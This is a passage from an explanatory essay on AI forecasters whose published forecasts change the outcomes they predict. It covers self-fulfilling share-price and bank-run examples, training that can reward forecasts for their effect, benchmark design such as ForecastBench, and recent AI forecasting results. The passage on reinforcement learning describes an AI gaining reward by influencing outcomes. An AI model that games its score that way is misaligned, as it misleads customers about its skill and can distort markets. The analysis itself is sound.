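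In the share-price example, if the AI first forecasts 85%, the true chance is 74.5%. When it changes its forecast to 74.5%, the true chance becomes 71.4%. The next update brings the true chance to 70.4%, and the forecasts approach 70%. The method needs no hidden forecasts, and the AI never learns to choose a forecast for its effect.

But the final forecast can depend on the starting one. In the bank-run example, an AI that starts with a forecast of 50% ends up at 10%, while one that starts at 70% ends up at 90%. Both AIs are honest, and neither is trying to ruin the bank. Both final forecasts are accurate, so somebody still has to decide which to publish, as in Manso's model of credit ratings.

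Developers can also bring back the incentive to influence prices by accident. Some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different answers and repeats those that score well, reward forecasts that scored well because they changed the outcome. Searching for the training settings that give the best total score does the same. A company could train each model correctly and still select for influence when it compares them.

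This training doesn't correct the score. In the direction example, a forecaster with no incentive to influence prices still gets 69% of its calls right, so customers need sealed or randomly withheld forecasts to measure its skill.

### What forecasting benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for AI forecasters mostly guard against a different problem, which is that a model may already have access to the answer. *Programming Prescience* (2026) cites work by Paleka and colleagues on leaks that give a model access to information published after the event. According to *RehearsalBench* (2026), Lopez-Lira and co-authors found that OpenAI's GPT-4o could recall exact economic and financial figures from its training data.

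ForecastBench, a leading benchmark, avoids leaks by using questions about future events. It draws them from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and public data series, and scores the answers with the Brier score as events unfold. *Foresight Arena* (2026) uses live prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. It criticises older benchmarks for leaks, relying on a central authority to keep honest records, and ranking AIs by trading profit instead of a proper scoring rule.

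Those fixes don't deal with a forecaster's influence on the outcome. Asking about the future instead of the past prevents a model from recalling the answer, but may let it change the answer. This probably matters little for most benchmark questions today, because few people trade on a contestant's answers. ForecastBench is more exposed on market questions that are still open, because it uses the crowd's current forecast as a provisional answer. If the crowd began to copy a popular AI, that AI's provisional score would improve before the questions were resolved.

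Schmitt recommends that financial benchmarks show how a model's accuracy changes as more money follows it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a related measure called performative power, a firm's ability to steer people through its predictions. Either measure would help customers judge how much of a forecaster's good record came from its followers' trades.

Influence is becoming more important because AI forecasts are now good enough to attract followers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant and down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still held the top four places in the individual ranking. A team of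 all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so an average of many AI forecasts isn't necessarily a good one.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). A bot was leading that summer's Metaculus Cup in late August.

AI forecasters also make money. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports that one company founder's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and that another founder's AI was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's overall direction.

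Influence probably doesn't explain the Kalshi profits if the AI held its contracts until they paid out, because buying a contract on an election or the weather rarely changes the result. Gains on shares are easier to inflate, because a trader can buy a share, persuade others to buy it, and sell after the price rises.
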